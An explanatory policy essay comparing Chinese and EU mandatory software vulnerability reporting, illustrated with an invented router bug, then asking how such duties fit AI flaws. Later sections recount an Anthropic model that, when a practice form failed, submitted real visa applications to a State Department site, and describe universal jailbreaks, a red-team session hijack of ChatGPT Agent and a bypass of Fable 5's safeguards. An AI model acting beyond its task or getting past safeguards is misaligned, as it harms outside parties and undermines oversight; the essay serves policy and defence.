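# What mandatory software vulnerability reporting teaches about requiring AI developers to report model flaws to governments

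## How software vulnerabilities are reported, and what China and the EU require

A vulnerability is a defect in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. Makers of phones, routers, browsers and industrial controllers find such defects in their own products, and outsiders find many more. For decades, the law in most countries let whoever found a flaw tell the maker, publish it, sell it or keep it secret, and let the maker fix it whenever it chose, or never. Mandatory vulnerability reporting adds one requirement, that the maker notify a state body of certain flaws within a fixed time. China introduced such a duty in September 2021, with a deadline of two days. The European Union's duty began to apply on 11 September 2026, with a first deadline of 24 hours.

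Governments are now writing similar reporting requirements for companies that develop AI models. These companies would have to report a wider range of problems than software bugs. The problems include jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent; dangerous capabilities, which are abilities found in testing that could help cause severe harm, such as assisting with biological weapons; and incidents in which an AI system has already done damage. The broad term for a defect in AI is an AI flaw, meaning a property of an AI model or system that lets it cause harm or break its developer's stated policy. The software laws are the closest precedent legislators have, but they are recent. China's has been in force for five years, and the EU's only since this autumn. How well the precedent applies to AI depends first on what the two laws require, which press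 accounts have misreported more than once.

### One bug, from discovery to fix

Tarn, an invented company, makes office routers in Denmark and sells them in Germany, Spain and China as well. The router has an administration page where the owner types a user name. Tarn's programmers set aside memory for 64 characters but forgot to check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the router stores which instruction to run next. A stranger who types a name of the right length and content can therefore make the router run his own commands. This vulnerability has existed since the first model went on sale, and nobody knows about it.

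On Day 0 Ana, an independent security researcher, finds the flaw. To confirm it, she writes a short program that sends the overlong name and gains control of the router. Such a program, or the method it uses, is called an exploit. As far as anyone can tell, only Ana knows about the flaw. It is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare.

Ana chooses coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. She could instead have sold the exploit to a broker, said nothing, or published at once, which would have warned router owners and attackers at the same time. On Day 3 she writes to Tarn's security address, and they agree on Day 90 as the latest date for publication. On Day 4 Tarn's engineers reproduce the attack, and perhaps ten people now know about the flaw.

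The engineers then write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the vulnerability. This one is a single line, but it does not reach customers until Day 41 because Tarn first has to look for the same mistake elsewhere in its code, test the new version on every model it sells and make sure the update does not take offices offline.

Meanwhile somebody else has found the flaw, and on Day 30 a criminal group uses it to enter the network of a Danish hospital. Ana, Tarn and the hospital do not know about the attack. On Day 33 the hospital's security contractor notices strange traffic and emails Tarn the logs. The flaw becomes an actively exploited vulnerability only with that email, because the term means a flaw that an attacker is known to have used against a real system without permission.

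Tarn releases the patch on Day 41 with a public notice, and Ana publishes her account the next day. Anyone, including attackers, can now find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions to see which line changed. The flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains dangerous to every customer who has not installed the update, and on Day 60 that may still be half of them.

A law could require Tarn to report at several points in this story. China's rule requires a report once Tarn first hears of the flaw, on Day 3, while the EU's requires one once Tarn first hears of the attack, on Day 33. Most of the other differences between the two laws follow from this one.

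### China's regulation of 2021

Three Chinese authorities jointly issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 September. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) gives these dates and summarizes the duties. The rules are also commonly known in English as the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (段 and 解, 2021), a commentary in Chinese, explains how the authorities divide the work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates the work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) manages vulnerabilities in general and supervises the telecoms and internet industries. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also supervises and pursues people who use vulnerabilities to commit crimes.

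段 and 解 list three groups with duties under China's rules: providers of network products, both hardware and software; network operators, the organisations that run networks; and the people and organisations that look for, collect or publish flaws. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* describes this last group as platforms and "white hats", people who look for flaws in good faith. Han Kun, the law firm behind the Chinese commentary, lists the two-day filing among the duties of product providers. Article 6, as reproduced in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" outsiders to report to the provider. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), an item on a security news site, therefore overstates the requirement when it says that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability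 must tell the government.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a recent legal guide, still describes the two-day report as current law but applies it to network operators. Han Kun's reading fits the regulation better, because the deadline is in Article 7, which covers product providers. Article 8 covers operators and requires them to verify and repair flaws in their networks, but it sets no filing deadline. So when Ana finds the flaw in Tarn's router, Chinese law would not require her to file anything with the state, but it would require Tarn to do so once she had told Tarn.

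The provider must keep a channel open for outside reports and retain the logs for at least six months. When it detects or learns of a suspected vulnerability, it must immediately verify it, assess the damage and the range of products affected, and organise a repair. Within two days it must report the flaw to MIIT's platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities. Article 7 requires the report to include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the provider must alert that supplier. It must also inform customers who need to take precautions.

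Press accounts usually give the limit as 48 hours, and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* counts the two days from the bug report. The trigger, the condition that makes a report compulsory, is that the provider knows about the flaw, regardless of how serious it is or whether anybody has used it in an attack. The provider cannot wait until it has a patch, so a typical report will describe a zero-day.

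Article 7 requires MIIT's platform to pass the filings on to the national response team, CNCERT, and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security. The wording does not establish whether the filings then reach the intelligence services, so that question needs separate evidence.

The regulation imposes few duties but many prohibitions on people outside the companies. The broadest prohibition is Article 4. The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021) quotes it as saying that no one may "illegally collect, sell or publish information on network product security vulnerabilities". The Record omits "illegally", which makes the article seem to ban all collecting or publishing. The article depends on other provisions to define what is illegal, so researchers have to read those too. 段 and 解 add that Article 4 also forbids helping attackers with technical support,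 advertising or payment services.

Article 9 governs publication. Nobody may publish a vulnerability before the provider has made a remedy available. A researcher who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the matter with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then decide whether to allow publication. Whoever publishes a flaw must publish the remedy at the same time. Article 9 also bans exaggerating the danger, releasing tools made to exploit the flaw, and publishing any vulnerability during major state events without the consent of the Ministry of Public Security.

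Some of this is close to what Ana did voluntarily, since she also waited for the patch. But her agreement with Tarn had an end date. Coordinated disclosure puts pressure on makers through that date, because a maker that does nothing for 90 days knows that its customers will read about the flaw on Day 91. Article 9 sets no such date, so the pressure on a slow maker has to come from MIIT.

Article 9 also forbids giving unpublished vulnerability information to overseas organisations or individuals. Vumetric reports an exception for the product's own provider, so a researcher in Shanghai who finds the flaw in Tarn's router may write to Tarn in Denmark. She may not send the unpublished details to the Danish response team, to a foreign colleague who could check her work, or to the German and Spanish companies that use the router.

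The regulation does not set fines itself. Articles 12 to 15 refer each kind of breach to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. Under that law as it stood in 2021, a provider that failed to remedy or report a flaw first received a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refused, or if harm followed, it faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (very roughly 7,000 to 75,000 US dollars), and the manager directly responsible faced a separate fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. China amended the law with effect from January 2026, so these amounts may have changed. The 2021 fines were small relative to the turnover of a large technology company, and any compliance with the rule probably owes more to the ministries' other powers over companies than to the fines.

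### The EU's trigger and its three deadlines

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, mainly regulates how makers build and maintain products. Its text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covers products with digital elements, meaning nearly any software or hardware that connects to a device or a network. Exceptions include medical devices, cars, certified aviation equipment and products developed only for national security or defence. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. NCSC Ireland, the Irish national cybersecurity authority, confirms the earlier date on its page *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

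Article 14 requires reports in two cases. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability in the maker's product. Article 3 defines this as a vulnerability for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission. Ana's exploit does not count, because she attacked her own router and is not malicious. A rumoured attack does not count either, because a rumour is not reliable evidence. A flaw that any competent attacker could use, but that no one is known to have used, is also excluded. The Act calls this an "exploitable vulnerability", a term Article 14 does not use.

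The second trigger is a severe incident that affects the security of the product. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. Suppose an intruder gets into the server that Tarn uses to send out updates. Tarn must report this even if its routers have no defect, because the intruder could now send malicious code to every one of them. The trigger covers some cases in which nothing bad has happened yet, and in that respect it is much wider than the one for vulnerabilities.

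From the moment the maker becomes aware, the reporting clock runs in stages:

- Within 24 hours the maker sends an early warning. For a vulnerability it need contain little more than the fact of exploitation and the EU countries in which, to the maker's knowledge, the product is on sale. For an incident the maker adds whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.
- Within 72 hours, counted from the same moment, comes a fuller notification with general information on the product, the general nature of the exploit and the vulnerability (or of the incident), the measures the maker has taken and those that users can take. The maker also indicates how sensitive it considers the information.
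- The final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other mitigating measure is available. It describes the flaw, its severity and impact, the fix and, where the maker has the information, the attacker. For a severe incident the final report is due within one month of the 72-hour notification.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting summarizes the same stages. The order in which details arrive matters as much as the deadlines. The maker owes the authorities general information until a remedy exists, and a full description afterwards, when it is less useful to attackers. Before then, the receiving team may ask for an intermediate report, which Article 14 describes as a status update. China's two-day filing, by contrast, includes the flaw's technical characteristics from the start.

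Tarn has no duty to report under EU law on Day 3. When the hospital's contractor writes on Day 33, Tarn must send the early warning by Day 34 and the notification by Day 36. The patch comes out on Day 41, so the final report is due by Day 55. The first two deadlines are less certain, because Article 14 does not fix how much checking a maker may do before it counts as aware. If the logs are ambiguous and Tarn needs two days to be sure that they show an attack through this flaw, it can argue that it had no reliable evidence until Day 35. A company that would rather report late therefore has some room to do so.

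Tarn must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them about any step that reduces the danger, such as closing the administration page to the internet. It has no fixed number of hours to do this, but if it fails to do so in time, the national team may inform users instead.

Under Article 69, the reporting duty also covers products within the Act's scope that were on the market before December 2027, although most of the rest of the Act does not apply to them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidance, the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, so a company may have to report an attack on a router that it will never patch. The law firm describes the boundary of the duty as "knowledge rather than existence", with no requirement to search through historic products. The guidance, published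 on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects market supervisors to use it to interpret the Act consistently.

All other reporting is voluntary. Under Article 15, makers and outsiders may report any vulnerability, incident or near miss, meaning an event that could have led to an incident but did not. If an outsider reports an attack that the maker has not heard of, the national team must tell the maker without undue delay. Submitting a voluntary report creates no additional obligations for the sender.

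### Where an EU report goes, and who may hold it back

A maker files once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public emergency team for cyberattacks. Each member state designates one CSIRT as coordinator for these reports. The report goes to the coordinator in the country where the maker mainly takes its decisions on product security, which for Tarn is Denmark. If the maker has no main establishment in the EU, Article 14 uses the first of these that applies: the country of its authorised representative, of its main importer, of its main distributor, or the country with the most users.

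Article 16 requires the first team to pass the notification without delay to the teams of the other member states where the product is on sale, here Germany and Spain. The first team must also give its country's market surveillance authority, which checks products and can order them off the market, the information it needs for its work. ENISA may inform the EU's network for managing cyber crises. If a flaw has no remedy yet, ENISA and the teams must share information about it under strict security protocols and only with those who need to know. Article 63 allows the Commission and member states to exchange sensitive information with authorities outside the EU where a confidentiality agreement exists.

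Sending an unpatched flaw to several national offices creates a risk, so Article 16 lets the first team to receive a report delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances on "justified cybersecurity-related grounds". The EU's legislators left the details to the European Commission, which supplied them in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), adopted on 11 December 2025 and published on 20 April 2026. The Commission's explanation of the act, on the Council of the EU's website, sorts the grounds into three types.

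The first type concerns the information itself. Two general tests come first. The risk of spreading the information must outweigh the benefit, and the usual handling rules, such as labels that fix how far a recipient may pass a document on, must be too weak to contain the risk. Then at least one of four conditions has to hold:

- The maker expects to provide a patch or other effective remedy within 72 hours. If it does not arrive in that time, the team must share the notification.
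- The notification contains enough to build an exploit, particularly where attackers with limited skills and resources could find and use the flaw. The team must share once a remedy is available.
- The team can give the others enough to protect their countries without sending the whole notification. The rest follows with the remedy.
- The team learned of the flaw as go-between in a coordinated disclosure. It may then wait for as long as strictly necessary and until the parties consent.

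The second type of delay applies to a particular recipient. If another country's team has suffered a break-in, or the first team has sufficient reason to believe the other team cannot keep the information confidential, the first team may withhold the information from that team until the problem is solved. The third type applies when the shared platform has been breached. The act permits delay in all three cases but never requires it.

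On Day 36 the Danish team would have to decide whether to delay sharing the full report about Tarn. The patch is five days away, so the 72-hour condition fails. The second condition may well hold, because a line such as "the user name field does not check length" almost tells an attacker how to exploit the flaw. The third looks the most sensible. The Danes could tell the German and Spanish teams to have customers close the administration page, and send the rest on Day 41. The act sets no maximum delay under the second and third conditions. If Tarn had needed four months for its patch, the delay could in principle have lasted four months, provided it was strictly necessary.

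None of these grounds limits what ENISA sees, but a narrower exception in Article 16, which the Commission's act restates, does. It applies only to the 72-hour notification, in "particularly exceptional circumstances", and only if the maker indicates one of three things: that attackers have used the flaw in no member state except the one receiving the report, that further sharing would harm that state's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then gets a summary, and if it sees a risk to the whole internal market it can recommend full release but cannot compel it. Tarn's case would meet the first condition on its face, since the only known victim is a Danish hospital. This is a little odd, because other countries would most want early warning of a flaw that has struck in one country and not yet spread.

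The act's grounds for leaving out a national team concern leaks. Its preamble gives the examples of a team that has been hacked, one that is badly short of resources and one that runs outdated software. The act does not list a team that keeps its files secure but hands them to its own country's spies. Someone could argue that the confidentiality clause covers this case, but the drafters do not seem to have had it in mind.

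### Whether the EU can fine anyone yet

Under Article 64 of the Act, a maker that breaches Article 14 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source software stewards, the organisations that support freely shared software, are exempt from all fines.

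As the Act is written, however, these fines do not apply before 11 December 2027. Article 71 sets that date for the whole regulation, with earlier dates only for Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products. Article 64, which sets the fines, has no earlier date. The Irish authority calls 11 September 2026 a "key enforcement date", and the reporting duty is binding from then, but for the first fifteen months a company that ignores it faces no fine under the Act. National law might impose penalties sooner. The Act also leaves open whether a regulator could punish a company in 2028 for failing to send a report in 2026, and the company's lawyers would surely contest such a penalty.

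Article 71 also omits Articles 15 to 17, which is more awkward. Article 14 cannot work without the platform and sharing rules in Article 16, so in practice everyone has to act as if Article 16 already applies. Addleshaw Goddard also describes voluntary reporting as available now. But Article 17 provides that notifying does not in itself increase the sender's liability, and, read strictly, the duty to report began to apply fifteen months before that protection. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, and a court might well read the provisions together.

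### The two laws side by side

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 sectors to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. It will not cover an unpatched flaw that nobody has used, because an incident must be one that "actually jeopardizes" a system or its information, as quoted in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expects the rule to cover about 316,000 entities. The requirement is not yet in force. The agency sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting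 Form* (2026).

China and the EU both require reports of flaws as well as incidents, but the risk a report creates differs. The EU requires a report only when at least one attacker already has the exploit, though a leak from the reporting platform would still do harm by giving it to more people. Under China's rule, the ministry may be the first to learn of the flaw after the finder and the maker, so the report itself increases the number of people who could attack. Whether that is worth it depends on what the ministry does with the information.

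The Chinese trigger gives the government earlier warning. In the story of Tarn's router, MIIT would have known of the flaw on Day 5, which was 25 days before the break-in at the hospital, and could have pressed Tarn to hurry or told operators to close the administration page. No EU authority would have heard of it until after the break-in, unless Tarn or Ana had volunteered it. The EU's legislators gave up this early warning, and in exchange EU authorities hold details of far fewer undisclosed flaws.

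The rules on publication differ just as sharply. The Act puts duties on makers and does not restrict what outside researchers may publish, so Ana could have announced the flaw on Day 1 without breaching it. The maker must disclose fixed vulnerabilities once the update is out, but may wait until users have had the chance to install it if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. This duty is in Annex I and starts in December 2027 with the rest of the Act.

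| | China, regulation of 2021 | EU, Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider learns of any vulnerability in its product | The maker learns that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product, or learns of a severe incident |
| Reporting clock | Two days | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a notification; final report 14 days after a remedy is available, or for an incident one month after the 72-hour notification |
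| Recipient | MIIT's platform | The national response team of the maker's main establishment and ENISA, simultaneously |
| Onward sharing | To CNCERT and a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security | To the response teams of member states where the product is on sale, with delay possible on limited grounds; to market surveillance authorities as needed |
| Limits on publication | None before a remedy exists, unless the ministries decide otherwise; no attack tools; no unpublished details to anyone abroad except the provider | No limit on outsiders; makers publish after the fix and may wait until users can install it |
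| Deadlines for Tarn's router | Day 5 | Days 34, 36 and 55 |

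## Which AI flaws resemble software vulnerabilities and which do not

Both laws depend on flaws sharing several features of Tarn's router bug. The engineers could locate the bug and reproduce the attack, Ana knew which maker to tell, a patch removed the flaw permanently, and secrecy was useful until the patch came out. If a flaw lacks any of these features, a report on it is harder to write, harder to check or less useful to the agency that receives it.

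### How a model differs from code

AI products contain ordinary code with ordinary bugs, but the model inside them works differently. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training on examples. To answer a request, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, usually picks one partly at random, and repeats. Further training makes the model more likely to refuse to help with a weapon, but no line of code enforces the refusal. Developers add classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, but these learn from examples too.

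A report of an AI flaw has to describe the model's behaviour, because nobody can point to the weights responsible for a harmful answer. Whether that behaviour is a flaw depends on what somebody expected of the model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a reporting tool of the same name, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines a vulnerability in exactly the same words as a hazard, and the only difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability".

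These definitions suit a voluntary form, which can be overly broad. They would make a poor trigger for a legal duty to report, because implicit policies are unwritten. If the duty covered only violations of explicit policies, a developer could narrow it by loosening its own rules.

AI flaws are also harder to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Participants in a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised this as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The remedy is to report how often the prompt succeeds. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A prompt that works one time in twenty can look harmless to an engineer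 who tests it twice, but an attacker who sends it sixty times has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Some flaws, which Longpre and colleagues call "universal", can also affect many companies' models at once. Even when a flaw affects only one company's model, the fault may lie in any of several layers. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products.

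AI flaws also differ from software vulnerabilities in how they can be patched. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, asks how a data scientist could "patch" a flaw, for example by retraining the model. Retraining can make a bad answer rarer, but it also changes other behaviour, and the developer can check the result only by sampling more answers. Developers who publish their model's weights can release a better version later, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

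### Six cases

| Case | Can it be pinned down? | Can others reproduce it? | Is there one responsible maker? | Is there a patch? | Does secrecy help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in an AI product | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the patch |
| One prompt that works sometimes | The prompt, but not the cause | As a rate | Usually | A filter or more training | A little |
| Jailbreak that works broadly | The method, but not the cause | As a rate | Often several | Partial | Yes, until filters are in place |
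| Dangerous capability | By test results | Yes, with the same test | Yes, until rivals catch up | No | Only for test details |
| Agent that crosses a boundary unprompted | By its logs | Rarely | The operator | Tighter limits | Rarely, because victims need to know |
| Flaw in an open-weight model | Depends on the flaw | Yes, by anyone | Yes, but it cannot recall copies | Only for those who want it | Yes, but with no end date |

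The software laws fit ordinary bugs in AI products well. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, found in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. In certain conditions, they let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined conventional security flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A report of these vulnerabilities would look like Ana's, with the component, the version, the steps and the damage, plus a success rate, and OpenAI could act on it alone.

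A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards only some of the time is a much weaker candidate for mandatory reporting. A useful report would give the exact prompt, the model and version, the route of access, the number of attempts and successes, and what the harmful answers contained. Only the developer could do much with this information, by adding the example to the training data for the model or its classifiers. A state agency would learn little and could receive an enormous number of such reports. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, November 2026) reported that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. If the leading products all fail under deliberate testing, the number of reports would mostly reflect how hard people tried to find failures.

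A jailbreak that works broadly deserves more attention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of abilities, in that case hacking abilities. Such methods are not rare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, though it found that they had improved, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

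A report on a universal jailbreak would contain the method, sample requests on several subjects, the success rate for each subject, and the results on other companies' models. The report would be as dangerous as an exploit for a zero-day, since anyone who read it could use the jailbreak. The developer could act on it, as could every other developer whose model fails in the same way. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore calls these findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

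A law that required reports only of universal jailbreaks would need a scale to separate them from narrow ones, or each developer would decide what counts as universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that laboratories already grade reports by private and inconsistent standards. A regulator could borrow from the severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that Anthropic wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others and has published. That scale does not cover biological or chemical weapons, so a reporting duty that included them would need another scale.

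A dangerous capability is not a defect in the usual sense. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it was so good at hacking. The skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find holes for the network's owner, so removing it would remove much of what customers want. A report would include which tests the developer ran, the scores, how hard the testers worked to draw the skill out, and whether safeguards were on. The developer can restrict access, while public agencies and the owners of likely targets can prepare. Such a report is also safer to circulate than a report of a jailbreak, because knowing that a model hacks well is of little use to an attacker who cannot use the model.

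### When the agent itself crosses the line

In 2026 an Anthropic model was being tested on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. There was no broken code to describe and no attacker, so neither China's reporting trigger nor the EU's vulnerability trigger would obviously have applied.

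On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test AI agents. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term. Under its definition, reproduced in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. A close call counts as a control near miss if the risk of such an incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent.

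A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas the source of a control incident is the AI system itself. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into somebody else's system. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. The definition therefore excludes events that an adversary primarily caused, for instance by prompt injection (planting instructions in material the agent reads) or by building a hidden trigger into the model.

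The exclusion makes sense for repair. If an outsider planted the instructions, the operator has to find the outsider and screen what the agent reads, whereas an agent that strayed by itself needs tighter limits or different training. But a State Department official who receives a false application cannot tell which happened, and the operator may not know for days. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a company director objects to the exclusion and to the guidance's focus on laboratories. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases at four companies between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. A mandatory rule could avoid the difficulty by requiring a report of the crossing first and its cause later, much as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act postpones the full description of a vulnerability.

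A report of a control incident would consist mainly of evidence. Under the guidance, operators should preserve the model's weights, its environment, the logs and any actions the controls rejected. Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA should focus on the unsanctioned action and its explanation. The operator can shut down the agent, revoke its passwords and rebuild whatever it touched, and the owners of affected systems can check their own records if someone tells them about the incident. Retraining could make later misbehaviour harder to detect, and the guidance advises against recovery methods that do so.

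NIST may divide its general advice the same way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### Flaws in models that anyone can download

Any of the flaws above can occur in an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The report would have to identify the exact release and whether the flaw persists in versions others have retrained. Sites that host the files can take them down, and cloud companies that run the model for customers can add filters. The developer can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch.

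Tarn faced a mild form of this problem, since half its customers might not have installed the update by Day 60. But those customers were the likely victims, so they had a strong reason to install it. The person who would have to install a safer version of a jailbroken model is often the attacker, who prefers the old one.

### Getting a report to whoever can act

According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers who find flaws in AI models struggle to find where to report them, face incompatible forms, and have to notify every affected company themselves because recipients do not normally pass reports on. They compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Most collect the model's name, but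 do not collect the version or route of access, which developers need to find the flaw, in a standard format.

Many developers do not want jailbreak reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* finds that 82 per cent of vendors have no disclosure policy specific to AI, and that policies are more likely to exclude a flaw if they label it a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

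The FLARE-AI tool replaces the separate forms with one. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the material may itself be a crime. Otherwise the form requires 6 fields and offers up to 30. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive it. By default, the tool keeps no central store of reports, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that would attract attackers.

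There is little evidence so far that the tool works. The project consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers used early prototypes to file flaws they had found before. They had trouble with ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, so the tool's developers changed the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and handling speed to future work. The tool does not prepare filings for regulators, and because it relies on what outsiders can see, it would rarely help with a control incident inside a laboratory. A law would have to get reports of those incidents from the developer.

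### When there is no patch to wait for

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the developer will patch the flaw. If no patch is coming, the finder has no clear point at which to publish. Publishing the flaw helps attackers, while keeping it secret indefinitely protects the developer's reputation as the flaw stays open. A duty to report to the government then adds one more party that must keep the secret indefinitely. On this argument, the software precedent fails because its central assumption doesn't hold, even if its reporting procedures can be applied to AI.

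*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of security testing for software and for AI, notes that many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. It cites adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, on which a decade of research has brought little progress. Anthropic has said that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

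But the argument confuses preventing jailbreaks in general with fixing the particular jailbreak in a report. A software company can fix the bug Ana found even though it cannot promise that its next product will have no bugs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that some software flaws have no patch either, and that defenders then block the known exploits, make attacks harder and add layers of protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. How well these fixes work depends on how their success is measured.

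Among fixes for AI flaws, filters have the best published figure for effectiveness. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, a public model based on Mythos. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the figure is Anthropic's and covers only that technique. If one attempt in a hundred still got through, somebody who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests than before. Even before the change, the filters were so strict that for a day they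 sent users who asked "What is protein?" to a weaker model.

Repeated attempts can be detected, however, and a developer that monitors conversations can ban the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fable 5 assesses each conversation after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures do not include misuse that both miss. Since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. However, a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, so the developer needs to check further before banning anyone. A determined user can also open another account.

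Withdrawing a model is a complete and very fast fix, but a drastic one, because every user can lose access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not guarantee that it would separate foreign nationals from other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. AI Central's *Grounded* puts the order at 5:21 pm and the first error messages for customers no later than 9:59 pm. No router maker could switch off every router it had sold in under five hours.

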